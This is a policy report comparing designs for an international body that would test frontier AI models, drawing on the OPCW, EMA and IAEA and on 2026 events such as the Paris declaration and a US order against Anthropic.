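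Komaitis's proposal addresses some of this through common standards, secure ways to share sensitive information, controlled access to models, and accreditation for institutes that can handle frontier systems safely. Somebody would still have to decide which institutes qualify and negotiate their access. That body could be much smaller than a global overseer, but it would need more authority than NAAIMES has.

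### A stricter network for chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) combines national laboratories with a small centre that checks them. Its inspectors can collect samples of soil, blood or industrial chemicals, and laboratories it has designated in member states analyse the samples sent off-site. The IAEA also uses national laboratories, but the OPCW's rules on how laboratories keep their designation are a clearer model for an AI network.

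To earn designation, a laboratory that analyses environmental samples must do well in proficiency tests, which the OPCW runs about twice a year. The OPCW sends out samples that may contain traces of chemicals connected with weapons, and gives participants 15 days to identify them. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that was not there. To qualify, it needs top marks in at least two of three consecutive tests, and at least the second-highest grade in the other. A newcomer therefore needs about a year to qualify, even if it makes no serious mistakes.

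Designated laboratories must retake the tests at least once a year. If a laboratory's results get worse, the OPCW can suspend it, and it receives no real samples until it improves. If it does badly enough, it loses its designation. Governments know which laboratories are in good standing, so a country cannot keep its laboratory on the list through diplomacy alone.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site for testing. The OPCW's own laboratory, near The Hague, organises the proficiency tests, prepares control samples and distributes samples to the designated laboratories. It leaves most of the off-site analysis to them, so it can be fairly small.

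A dispute in 2018 showed how useful this arrangement can be. After someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury, British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok nerve agent, and Russia denied involvement. The OPCW collected its own samples, and its designated laboratories confirmed the British result.

Russia's foreign minister then announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW replied that the substance came from a control sample, which its own laboratory had prepared to check the Swiss laboratory's work. Other governments did not have to rely on Britain's account of the Novichok or Switzerland's of the control sample. Russia still rejected the findings, so even a strict network cannot make a government accept an unwelcome result.

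NAAIMES has none of these rules.

| Rule | OPCW laboratories | NAAIMES institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Three good proficiency results in a row | Membership agreed between governments |
| Later checks | A proficiency test at least once a year | None required |
| Repeat testing | At least two laboratories for each off-site sample | Occasional and voluntary |
| Poor work | Suspension or loss of designation | No formal consequence |
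| Centre | A laboratory that prepares tests and controls | A coordinating member, with no joint laboratory |

The pilot was close to a proficiency test. Three institutes measured the same thing, which exposed a fault that had shifted Singapore's first GSM8K score by more than six points. The members openly published the original score, but it did not affect Singapore's standing.

Strict treatment might have done more harm than good in that case. Singapore fixed the fault and then ran most of the language tests in the next two exercises. The network had only ten members, too few to exclude an institute over one software bug. A sensible rule would give an institute time to correct an error and take a new test, and suspend it only if it kept making serious mistakes.

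Checking a laboratory's work is also easier in chemistry, because the OPCW knows what it has put in a sample, whereas nobody knows everything a frontier model can do. An AI network could test its institutes on models with planted skills, as suggested earlier for private evaluators, but an institute that passed could still be dishonest about a model from its own country.

Repeat testing is a better protection against that kind of dishonesty. A government might press its own institute to soften a finding, but it would find it much harder to influence a second institute abroad. If each institute had a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only 1% of the time. That figure would be higher if they used the same tasks and scorers, because their mistakes would overlap.

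Two institutes could work at the same time, so repeat tests need not add much time. A full evaluation took 42 days in the earlier timetable. If the scores disagreed and both teams repeated the 14-day test run, the total would be 56 days, just inside the 60-day wait that Amodei proposed. But the teams would have to find the cause of the disagreement while still reviewing the first results, which would be difficult without shared logs.

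Strict entry rules could also shut out the countries that most need to build expertise. For most of the OPCW's history, no African laboratory held a designation. An AI agency could reduce this problem by designating institutes for particular kinds of test. Kenya's institute might qualify first for fraud tests in Kiswahili on open models and add other tests as its staff and equipment improved.

The agency could start a two-institute rule almost immediately for open models, because every institute can download them. Very few institutes could take part in testing closed models. A second opinion on an American company's most advanced model would probably have to come from AISI, if the company agreed, or from the EU AI Office, if it could spare the staff.

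## What governments and developers would agree to

Governments and developers decide who may test closed models, and they would have to approve much of what an international agency did. The number of approvals the agency needed would depend on where its testers came from.

### What each design would need

An agency needs a founding agreement, regular funding, access to models and permission to share its testers' findings. The four designs in the table are ordered by how much consent they need, from least to most.

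| Design | Founding agreement | Regular budget | Access to closed models | Permission to share results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institutes | None to start, since NAAIMES works without a treaty | A small secretariat; each government pays for its own institute | The agreements institutes already have with developers | From the developer and the institute's government |
| Private evaluators | A few willing states could open a register | A small staff to check evaluators; others could pay for the tests | Contracts between evaluators and developers | From the developer, by contract |
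| Lent experts | An agency with authority to direct them | Core staff, site and computing | New agreements between the agency and developers | From the developer and, for secret knowledge, the lending government |
| Agency laboratory | A treaty and an agreement with a host country | About $62.5 million a year in the earlier example | New agreements, or a right in the treaty | From the developer, unless the treaty grants it |

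The network ranks first because governments have already given most of the consent it needs. A register of private evaluators would be new, but developers already sign contracts with evaluators, and no state would have to lend staff or host a laboratory. The two designs need similar amounts of consent, but the network would need more than a voluntary register if NAAIMES members had to treat each other's results as binding.

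Lent experts rank third because governments would first have to create an agency that can direct them. UNSCOM, the inspectorate for Iraq, got its authority from the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution. Each lending government would then have to release people it needs at home, and developers would have to admit another country's officials. The laboratory would also need a host country, a secure site and money promised by members years ahead.

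Twenty countries could afford a laboratory without the United States or China, but they could not supply it with closed models. The laboratory in the earlier example costs $155 million to set up and then $47 million a year to run. If 20 countries split this equally, each would pay $7.75 million at the start and $2.35 million a year.

This ranking assumes that developers consent to testing. To test a closed model against its developer's wishes, an agency using any of the four designs would need a law requiring access, either in the developer's home country or in a market too important for the developer to leave. With such a law, the designs would differ mainly in money and staffing. Under any of them, the agency could test open models without the developer's permission.

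### Who signed the September call

The leaders' call for an institution that could "enable verification" had 22 signatories at launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland. They came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included both Finland's president and its prime minister. Among the countries were Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The statement stayed open for other leaders to join.

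Neither the United States nor China signed at launch. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, all members of NAAIMES, did not sign either. None of the 20 signatories is home to a leading frontier developer, so they were mostly asking for access to models that companies in other countries control.

The 20 countries have some influence as customers. Eight belong to the EU, whose AI Act already gives the Commission a right to test models sold there. The other 12 could refuse to buy untested models for public use, although a developer might barely notice losing a small country's business.

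### What the Paris signatories promised

Seven weeks later, governments and companies agreed on a more detailed text at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists all the signatories. Nine states signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. So did nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

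*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a different list of six countries and ten companies, which leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and includes Sakana AI. The Dutch government's list is probably more reliable, since the Netherlands signed the text. Neither list includes Google, Meta, the United States or China. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but did not sign.

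Britain's signature matters most for testing, because AISI has the best access to closed models of any institute outside the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the three leading American developers, also signed the declaration. An agency would want the support of all three signatories, so the details of their promises matter.

They promised very little on access. Developers will "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk, and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives one evaluator limited access shortly before release could plausibly say it already complies. The leaders in September had wanted mandatory testing and enough access to assess the risks.

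A more generous reading is that developers that keep to existing practice would be offering more than they did a year earlier, because that practice now includes embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI. The wording may also protect the confidential agreements that AISI and CAISI already have. But a new agency has no existing arrangements, and it could not use the declaration to demand any.

The developers made a firmer promise about shutting models down. They said they will set up mechanisms to stop models within their control, "including during training and internal use", but they did not promise outsiders access at those stages.

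The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results. This would help an agency compare different testers' work. But the text does not specify who decides what is sensitive, and a developer could easily apply that label to any result that would hurt sales.

Otherwise, the signatories rely on institutions that already exist. They recognise that NAAIMES can help make results more comparable, and they leave safety standards to "competent national authorities" working with independent third-party evaluators. National institutes and private evaluators both fit this plan. The text does not propose an international laboratory or lending experts to one. The signatories cite the September call but do not repeat its request for an international institution. They agreed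 only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for reporting incidents would help.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration can't be enforced, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms seem fair, but some signatories might not have agreed to firmer wording.

The developers' chief executives had sounded keener on international work at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models. An agency could cite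 these speeches when it asked for access. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all favoured a US-led body, so they may have meant the US government to be the main verifier.

### What the United States would accept

The US government has rejected international control of AI. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme to control for the artificial intelligence", according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to 尚 and 谭's report for China's state news agency, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

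Yet the United States helped create NAAIMES and has stayed in it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the network and says the American institute hopes to use it to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CAISI's domestic instructions, from June 2025, are to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards.

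A network with those aims would have difficulty admitting China, and so would an agency that simply took over NAAIMES. But CAISI's words also suggest that Washington might support shared methods that serve American companies and do not bind anyone. It might therefore accept a register of private evaluators that companies used voluntarily, but it would almost certainly reject a laboratory with a right to enter American companies.

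Congress may be more open to compulsory testing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December: the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. None of them is law, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer.

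Any of these bills would give an American regulator legal access, but not an international agency. The agency could still gain a lot if Congress also let the regulator share results abroad. Without that permission, a stronger American regulator might make other countries more dependent on Washington, because it would know much more than they did and would not have to tell them any of it.

### What China and Russia want

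The public positions of the United States and China are almost opposite. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) described the United States as rejecting international controls at the September meeting and China as calling for shared global governance. 尚 and 谭 reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for more solidarity and equal weight for development and security.

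China has also backed new international bodies. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it supported talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. China would therefore probably prefer a UN agency to an expanded NAAIMES.

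Supporting an agency is much easier than consenting to inspections, though. Neither Chinese proposal committed the country's developers to letting foreigners test models before release. In *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, Zhang (2026) wrote in the state-run Global Times that the two companies were expected to brief the Council. But none of the four invited speakers whom 尚 and 谭 named was from either company. This is a small detail, but an agency would need to know whether Chinese developers could deal with it directly or only through their government.

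China has meanwhile been developing its own rules. Zhang reported that on 14 September the authorities issued a third version of their AI safety framework, which updated its classification of risks. An agency might find it easier to compare that classification with Western ones than to negotiate access to an unreleased Chinese model.

Russia wants governments to decide on controls at the national level. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council that any dialogue should be inclusive, held between governments and based on consensus. An agency that needed consensus could hardly publish a finding against a member state's developer. Since Russia and the United States can both veto Security Council resolutions, the Council seems unlikely to create an UNSCOM for AI. A treaty among willing states, or a looser body without a treaty, is more likely.

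### Carney's technology stability body

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in September that a looser body, a global "technology stability" board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would make sense, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. It brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, which agree on standards and apply them at home. It has a small secretariat in Basel, and its decisions do not legally bind its members, which include both the United States and China.

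That model would need little consent and would suit a network of national institutes. But most AI institutes can only ask developers for access, whereas a central bank can already make commercial banks open their books.

After speaking with G7 counterparts on 22 September, Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described a more ambitious "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release. Carney's comparison was to the Financial Stability Board, which does not inspect individual banks, so Solomon's version would need testers and model access that the comparison does not cover. Canada has not published a design showing which version it wants. When asked the next day whether Canada was leading the work, Solomon described its domestic efforts.

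Carney raised the subject again in November at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, a day after meeting President Xi Jinping. He called the absence of global governance an "enormous risk" and cited dangers to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). Canada's account of the meeting with Xi records an agreement to strengthen cooperation but includes no mechanism or timetable, as EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) noted.

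Canada is well placed to make the proposal. It is the only country that signed the September call at launch, signed in Paris and has its own seat in NAAIMES. It has no leading frontier developer to protect, which makes it a more neutral sponsor, but it also has no models of its own to offer.

### When the developers' government steps in

Two events in 2026 showed how much an agency would depend on the government of the country where developers are based. The first was the American order against Anthropic. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round the safeguards on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Within about a day, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model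 to any "foreign person" anywhere.

The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting down both models for everyone, and they stayed offline for 18 days. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

That order would have disrupted most arrangements for testing closed models. A foreign laboratory using remote access would have lost access to the model, and so would a British evaluator working inside Anthropic. An agency partway through a 42-day evaluation would have needed at least 60 days to finish, which is all of Amodei's shorter waiting period. The agency could still have run weights already stored on its own computers, but doing so might have broken American law.

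Going to court would have been too slow. Rasser calls the order's legal basis shaky, because it is unclear whether export law covers a foreigner who uses a model on American servers. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, 11 days into the shutdown, and access returned a week later. An agency would do better to negotiate a standing licence for its evaluators before any dispute.

The June case also supports having an agency. Rasser says it remains unclear whether any third party checked Amazon's claims, and Anthropic complained that the government had given it no specific details of the danger. A neutral team with agreed access could have finished the 10-day quick screen from the earlier timetable well before the shutdown ended. Rasser wants an American review agency to do this sort of work, with a path towards mutual recognition among allies. He also mentions Anthropic's bad relations with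 the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, but his argument does not depend on the order being retaliation.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid after the Americans had briefed it, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

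The companies had a good reason to limit who knew about the weaknesses. If an agency had found them and told all its members at once, any member could have used the information to break into the others' systems before anyone could fix the flaws. But a government that hears first gets a head start, and American intelligence agencies attack foreign networks as well as defend American ones. Other countries had to trust the US government to warn them in time.

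An agency that tested unreleased models would sooner or later make a discovery like this, so its members would need to agree beforehand on who hears about a dangerous finding, in what order and how soon. They might let a few security-cleared officials from several countries see it at once. Without such a rule, American developers or their government would probably refuse to let the agency test for the most sensitive abilities.

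### Is a network the only feasible start?

The case for starting with a network depends mostly on what the large powers will tolerate. The United States already belongs to one and rejects anything that looks like a global controller. The Paris signatories, including two leading developers, chose to build on existing networks. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, gives another reason in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He thinks an AI agency like the IAEA is unlikely because states could not verify compliance, given that the most advanced work is secret, AI has a huge number of users, and it spreads quickly into other systems.

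Kozyulin's point about secrecy applies to testing, but his other points apply mainly to a ban or to controls on who may have the technology. An agency that tested new frontier models would deal with a few developers and would not need to track every user. His argument suggests that a comprehensive ban is impractical, but it does not rule out an agency with a narrower job.

The claim that a network is the only feasible start is also too strong for open models. A few willing governments could rent computers and begin testing these models within weeks, using borrowed staff or private evaluators. The claim is much closer to the truth for closed models before release, because AISI and CAISI already have access and a new body might spend years negotiating for it.

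The main objection is that a temporary arrangement could become permanent and leave most countries dependent on a few. Of the 20 countries that signed the September call at launch, four have their own seats in NAAIMES, eight are represented through the EU, and eight, including Norway, South Africa and Türkiye, have no seat. Even members can end up in minor roles, as Kenya and Canada did in the joint exercises.

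The IAEA's experience suggests that such dependence can last for decades. The agency planned to use national laboratories from the 1970s and still sends them most of its environmental samples. The laboratories' governments had little reason to pay for a replacement while the arrangement worked, although the network of laboratories gradually took in more countries.

If the excluded countries refused to use the network, they would be just as dependent, because they would still be using closed models but would have no test results from them. They would gain more by negotiating while the large members want their support. They could ask for specific commitments, such as seats for new institutes, written rights to see results, and a date for reviewing who does what.

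A good first step would be for the Paris signatories to publish findings, as they promised. This requires no new access, would help countries without institutes most, and is easy to check. If the shared repository is still empty in a year, the worry about dependence will seem much more justified.

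## Mixed designs, and the options compared on one example

An agency could combine several sources of testers. For example, it could leave most of the tests to national institutes and keep a small technical core of its own staff to assign the tests, check them and repeat some. The IAEA and the OPCW work roughly this way. So does the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which pays national experts to assess medicines and funds itself mostly from companies' fees.

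### What the core should keep

An agency deciding whether to delegate a job could ask whether the people doing it could hide an unwelcome finding. Delegating a test to a laboratory is fairly safe because someone else can repeat it, but other jobs are much harder to check.

The core should choose the tests and fix the scoring method before anyone sees a result. An institute that chose its own tests could protect its country's developer without falsifying anything, by leaving out a test that the developer's model would probably fail. The core should also decide who tests which model. Otherwise developers would tend to choose the most lenient laboratories, and governments would ask to test their own companies' models.

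Secret reference tests would let the core check both models and laboratories. Some would be tasks that no laboratory has seen, and others open models with planted skills. But a task may not stay secret once the agency has run it on a developer's servers. If the core had 200 secret tasks and retired 20 after each closed model, it would run out after ten models, or four months at 30 evaluations a year, so it would probably have to save most of them for repeat tests.

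The core should repeat a share of the tests and settle disagreements between laboratories. When two laboratories report different scores, somebody has to read both sets of logs, find the cause and decide which score counts. If the laboratories settled it themselves, the one with better access or a more powerful government would probably win.

Outsiders can do most other work, including running the tests, writing most of the tasks, translating them and storing open models. Some would do it better than the core could. Kenya's institute knew more about local fraud than a central team would, and security-cleared national experts can judge weapons instructions that the core's staff may not be allowed to read.

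A core of 25 people might have eight test designers, five people to assign work and negotiate access, four engineers, four statisticians and four people for disputes and administration. These numbers are guesses. The core would have most of the authority over test design but would need little infrastructure. It could test open models on rented computers, but for closed models it would need a right to enter developers' sites. Without that right, it could choose a test for a closed model but could not check whether the laboratory had run it honestly.

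### How the European Medicines Agency divides the work

A company that wants a single approval to sell a new medicine throughout the EU sends its evidence to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). EMA's committee for human medicines, which has a member from every EU country, appoints two lead assessors from different countries, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur. Each works with a team of experts, mostly from national medicines authorities.

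According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, the two teams assess the evidence independently and write separate reports. Peer reviewers check the reasoning, other committee members comment, and the committee combines the reports into one list of questions for the company. This takes up to 120 days. The clock then stops while the company answers. The teams assess the answers and usually ask more questions, and the committee must give its opinion by day 210, not counting the stops. The committee usually reaches a consensus, but when it does not, it publishes the dissenting members' names and views.

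Countries without a lead role can also check the work. *Assessing the credibility of a drug’s effects* describes how the Dutch authority evaluates both the medicine and the lead teams' reports when two other countries are in charge.

A company that disagrees with the opinion has 15 days to request a re-examination. A different rapporteur and co-rapporteur then examine the disputed points, and they may use only the evidence available the first time. An AI agency could copy this procedure almost unchanged. The rule against new evidence would stop a developer from fixing its model and then claiming that the first result was wrong.

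EMA is much larger than the core described above. Its *Budget 2026* (2025) provides for 967 posts, only 45 of them for experts on loan from national governments. EMA can also draw on over 5,000 experts through more than 50 national authorities, according to its *Key figures in 2025*.

The national authorities get a fixed share of each fee. The European Union's (2024) fee regulation sets a fee of €865,200 for an application for a medicine with a new active substance. The rapporteur's authority receives €272,200, and the co-rapporteur's receives almost as much, €237,100, for the second opinion. Another €25,500 goes to the authority that leads on the company's plan for managing risks after approval. EMA keeps the remaining €330,400, or 38%.

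Under the rules, EMA pays national authorities the same amount whichever country they come from, and normally pays them in full even when it gives the company a discount. An authority therefore has no financial reason to avoid small companies that pay reduced fees.

Fees provide €563.2 million of EMA's €615.5 million budget for 2026, so the agency depends heavily on the industry it regulates. But companies pay the same fee whatever the result, and they do not choose their assessors. More than half of the fee income, about €318 million, comes from annual charges on medicines already approved, including charges for safety monitoring, so one angry applicant could do little damage to EMA's finances. An AI agency could likewise combine an annual levy on developers with a fee for each evaluation.

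### What EMA does badly

EMA is slow by the standards of AI. According to its *Key figures in 2025*, the average medicine took 421 days from the start of evaluation to the European Commission's final decision. Even the accelerated procedure took 209 days. On the earlier timetable, an AI agency could do ten full evaluations in a row in 421 days.

Much of that time is spent waiting for companies, in pauses called clock-stops. *European priority review vouchers for neglected disease product development* splits the average for 2015–2021 into 194 days of assessment, 159 days of clock-stops and 60 days for the Commission's decision. Clock-stops averaged 159 days again in 2025, after a peak of 205 in 2022, according to EMA's *Key achievements in 2025*.

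The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a single national agency, is faster than EMA. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs* that the FDA's median approval time for new active substances in 2024 was 356 days, against 430 at EMA. But EMA's division of work between countries probably explains only a small part of the gap. *An Evaluation of the Swissmedic Regulatory Framework for New Active Substances* found a much larger gap for 2019–2021, with medians of 428 days at EMA and 244 at the FDA. The agencies' own assessment took 218 days at EMA and 184 at the FDA, a difference of about a month. All 107 of EMA's medicines went through more than one round of assessment, while most of the FDA's needed only one.

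The EU has decided to shorten the procedure. Its new medicines law enters into force on 23 December 2026 (RAPS, *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026), but most of it will apply only from December 2028 (EPTRI, *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted*, 2026). EMA expects the reform to reduce the assessment limit from 210 days to 180 and the number of scientific committees for human medicines from five to two. All else equal, saving 30 days would shorten the 2025 average by about 7%.

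The network is also short of people. In June PharmTech (2026) quoted the chair of EMA's board on "shared pressures on resources, expertise and capacity". One response has been to seek fewer second opinions. In March 2025 EMA began a two-year pilot in which a single rapporteur handles the simpler applications for biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biological medicines. This may be sensible for familiar products. But an AI agency under similar pressure might save money by cutting repeat tests, so its founding rules should set a minimum number of them.

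Late applications waste some of the scarce expertise. EMA's *Update on Rapporteur appointments* reports that company delays led to a change of rapporteur in 5–8% of appointments over four years. AI developers also change their release dates, so the core would need spare laboratories.

EMA was able to replace Britain, one of its most important members, after Brexit. Britain had overseen almost a quarter of all human medicines approved through the central procedure, according to Pink Sheet's *Massive Reallocation of UK Rapporteurships Likely As EMA Plans For Future* (2017). EMA transferred responsibility for more than 370 medicines from Britain to the remaining 27 countries, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Redistributes Responsibility For 370 Drugs Currently Overseen By UK*. An AI network could not replace AISI or the American institute so easily, because the other institutes have much less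 access to closed models.

EMA also has two advantages that an AI agency would lack. Companies cannot sell a medicine without approval, so they have a strong reason to answer EMA's questions. And EMA mostly reviews evidence that companies produce. Its 2026 budget for laboratory tests of medicines already on the market is only €1.3 million. An AI agency that wanted its own evidence would have to pay for tests as well as assessors, and would need a law to make developers wait for the results.

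### Five ways to run 30 evaluations a year

The comparison below has each option carry out 30 full evaluations a year. It uses the earlier prices of $300,000 a year for each member of staff and $0.8 million per evaluation for computing and specialists. The other inputs are assumptions.

- The clock starts when the agency has a legal basis, money and a director, so the times leave out treaty negotiations. These would probably delay the laboratory most.
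- The laboratory takes 24 months to set up, roughly as long as the IAEA took to finish the first building in its modernisation project. Lent experts take two months, as UNSCOM's first inspectors did. A core takes eight months, about as long as UNMOVIC needed to hire its staff.
- A register of private evaluators takes six months, with provisional licences, and an agreement among national institutes takes one.
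- The agency's own staff and lent experts have no access agreements, so their first evaluation takes 110 days. Private evaluators and institutes already have access, so theirs takes 42.
- The register needs 20 staff, the institutes' secretariat 10 and the core 25. Private evaluators charge $1 million per evaluation, which allows for overheads and matches the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues gave for a second-level audit.
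- One institute tests each model, and the core repeats six of the 30 tests.

| Option | Yearly cost to the agency or its payers | First result on a closed model | Time per test with access agreed | Who could block or bias it, besides the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency laboratory | $62.5 million | 28 months | 42 days | The host country, through visas, power or chips; large contributors; the laboratory's own blind spots |
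| Lent experts | $55–57 million, plus $9 million in salaries paid by governments | 6 months | 42 days, or longer when staff change | Lending governments, by recalling people or choosing whom to send |
| Private evaluators | $36 million | 7 months | 42 days | Whoever pays them; their home governments, through export controls |
| National institutes | $27 million | 2–3 months | 42 days | The American and British governments, which could soften or withhold findings |
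| Core with national institutes | $36.3 million | 2–3 months; 12 months for the first repeat test | 42 days, or 70 for a repeated test | The same governments could withhold access, but a biased institute would risk discovery |

The table leaves out some costs. National institutes look cheapest mainly because governments have already paid for the institutes' core teams, software and any secure sites, so the $27 million covers only the extra tests and a secretariat.

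Cost is a weak reason to prefer the core with national institutes to the agency laboratory, because most of the difference in cost comes from the secure site. The laboratory's price includes $20.5 million a year for the site, and the core's does not. Without a site, the laboratory would cost $42 million, only $5.7 million more than the core and its institutes. If computing rose to $2.95 million per evaluation, as in the earlier example with 59 attempts at each task, a laboratory without a site would be cheaper, at $115.5 million compared with $124.5 million for the core and its institutes.

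Speed is a better reason for a mixed design. A laboratory that took 28 months to report on its first closed model would miss several generations of models. Even that may be optimistic, since the IAEA's whole project took more than six years. Lent experts could start much sooner, but they would have to do their first tests on developers' premises while builders worked on the laboratory.

If two institutes tested every model, as the OPCW requires for chemical samples that leave the site, the network would cost $51 million a year. The core costs less because it repeats only a fifth of the tests. Whether a fifth is enough depends on how often laboratories misreport results and how easily the core could detect this.

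### What repeat testing buys

Suppose a laboratory misreports a share *f* of its results. The core repeats a share *s* of them, and when it repeats a misreported one, it notices the discrepancy with probability *d*. The chance that any given result is misreported and the core catches it is therefore f × s × d. After *n* results, the chance of at least one catch is:

1 − (1 − f·s·d)ⁿ

If a laboratory misreports one result in ten and the core notices four out of five discrepancies, then f = 0.1 and d = 0.8. The table gives the core's chance of catching at least one discrepancy after 15 results and after 50. If two laboratories shared the 30 evaluations equally, each would produce 15 results a year.

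| Share of results repeated | Chance of a catch after 15 results | Chance of a catch after 50 results | Yearly cost of the repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 55% | $4.8 million |
| 50% | 46% | 87% | $12 million |
| 100% | 71% | 98% | $24 million |

Repeating a fifth of the results would probably not expose the laboratory in its first year. Fifty results would take more than three years, and by then the agency would have published about five false ones. But a 21% risk each year of being caught by the core might deter a laboratory that expected to lose its designation as a result. The core could also collect evidence faster by counting each evaluation's hacking, biology and deception results separately, though one team's errors across the three would probably be related.

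The formula assumes that results are independent, and that the chances of the laboratory misreporting a result, the core repeating it and the core noticing the misreporting are the same for every result. There are several reasons to doubt this.

The core might miss the same errors as a laboratory, perhaps because both teams use the same faulty scorer. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the core's methods can expose all of the laboratory's false results and a 20% chance that they can expose none. If the core repeats half the results, its chance of catching a false one after 50 results falls from 87% to 74%. Repeating more tests cannot raise that chance above 80%. The core should therefore write some of its own tasks and scoring software, even if Inspect is good enough for most work.

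Misreported results are also unlikely to be scattered at random, because an institute has most reason to mislead about its own country's developers. Suppose ten of its 50 results concern those developers, and these ten include all five false results. If the core repeats all ten, it will almost certainly catch at least one false result. If it repeats ten chosen at random from all 50, the chance is only about 59%. But an institute that knew the core always repeated results on its own country's developers could report unfairly harsh results for foreign rivals instead, so the core should also repeat a random selection of the other results.

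The core should choose which results to repeat only after the laboratory has filed its report, because a laboratory that knew the choice in advance could report those results honestly and lie about the rest. The core's 14-day test run and 14-day review therefore come after the laboratory's work, which brings a repeated test to 70 days in the comparison. The developer would also have to keep the same version of a closed model available until the core had finished.

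The formula does not account for false alarms. British and American testers got reading scores 9.4 points apart on the same model without anyone cheating. If 5% of honest results showed a suspicious gap when the core repeated them, an honest laboratory would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten repeats, and a 72% chance in 25. The core should treat a gap as a reason to read the logs and run the test again, not as proof of misconduct.

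### Which part to build first

An agency that starts with the network could publish its first result on a closed model within three months, using the access that institutes already have. But the core would not complete its first repeat test on a closed model until about month 12. By then the network would have published roughly 23 results that the agency had not checked. The core could review some of them later if laboratories kept their transcripts, but it might no longer have access to the same versions of closed models.

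The core might also never be set up. Institutes that had worked without a checker for several years would have little reason to accept one, and their governments would save money by doing nothing. If the network comes first, its founding agreement should set a date for the core, provide money to hire it and give it the right to repeat tests.

Building the core first would avoid this problem. Its staff could set the methods before laboratories adopted different ones, and they could test open models on rented computers within weeks. But until laboratories joined, the core would have nothing to check and would in effect be a small laboratory. It would also have to negotiate access that AISI and the American institute already have.

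Older agencies have taken both approaches. When EMA opened in 1995, national authorities had been assessing medicines for decades. The IAEA planned its own laboratory and its network together in the 1970s. Neither agency had to test products that developers replaced every few months, so the case for starting with people who already have access is stronger for AI.

Trager and colleagues suggested that a small group of states might start and admit others later. They thought an early start could help negotiations for a wider agreement, because the founders would have something to fall back on if the talks failed. They wanted states to agree on the structure within six months of a summit and to develop the technical standards separately. An agency could likewise settle early who checks whom and leave the details of the tests until later.

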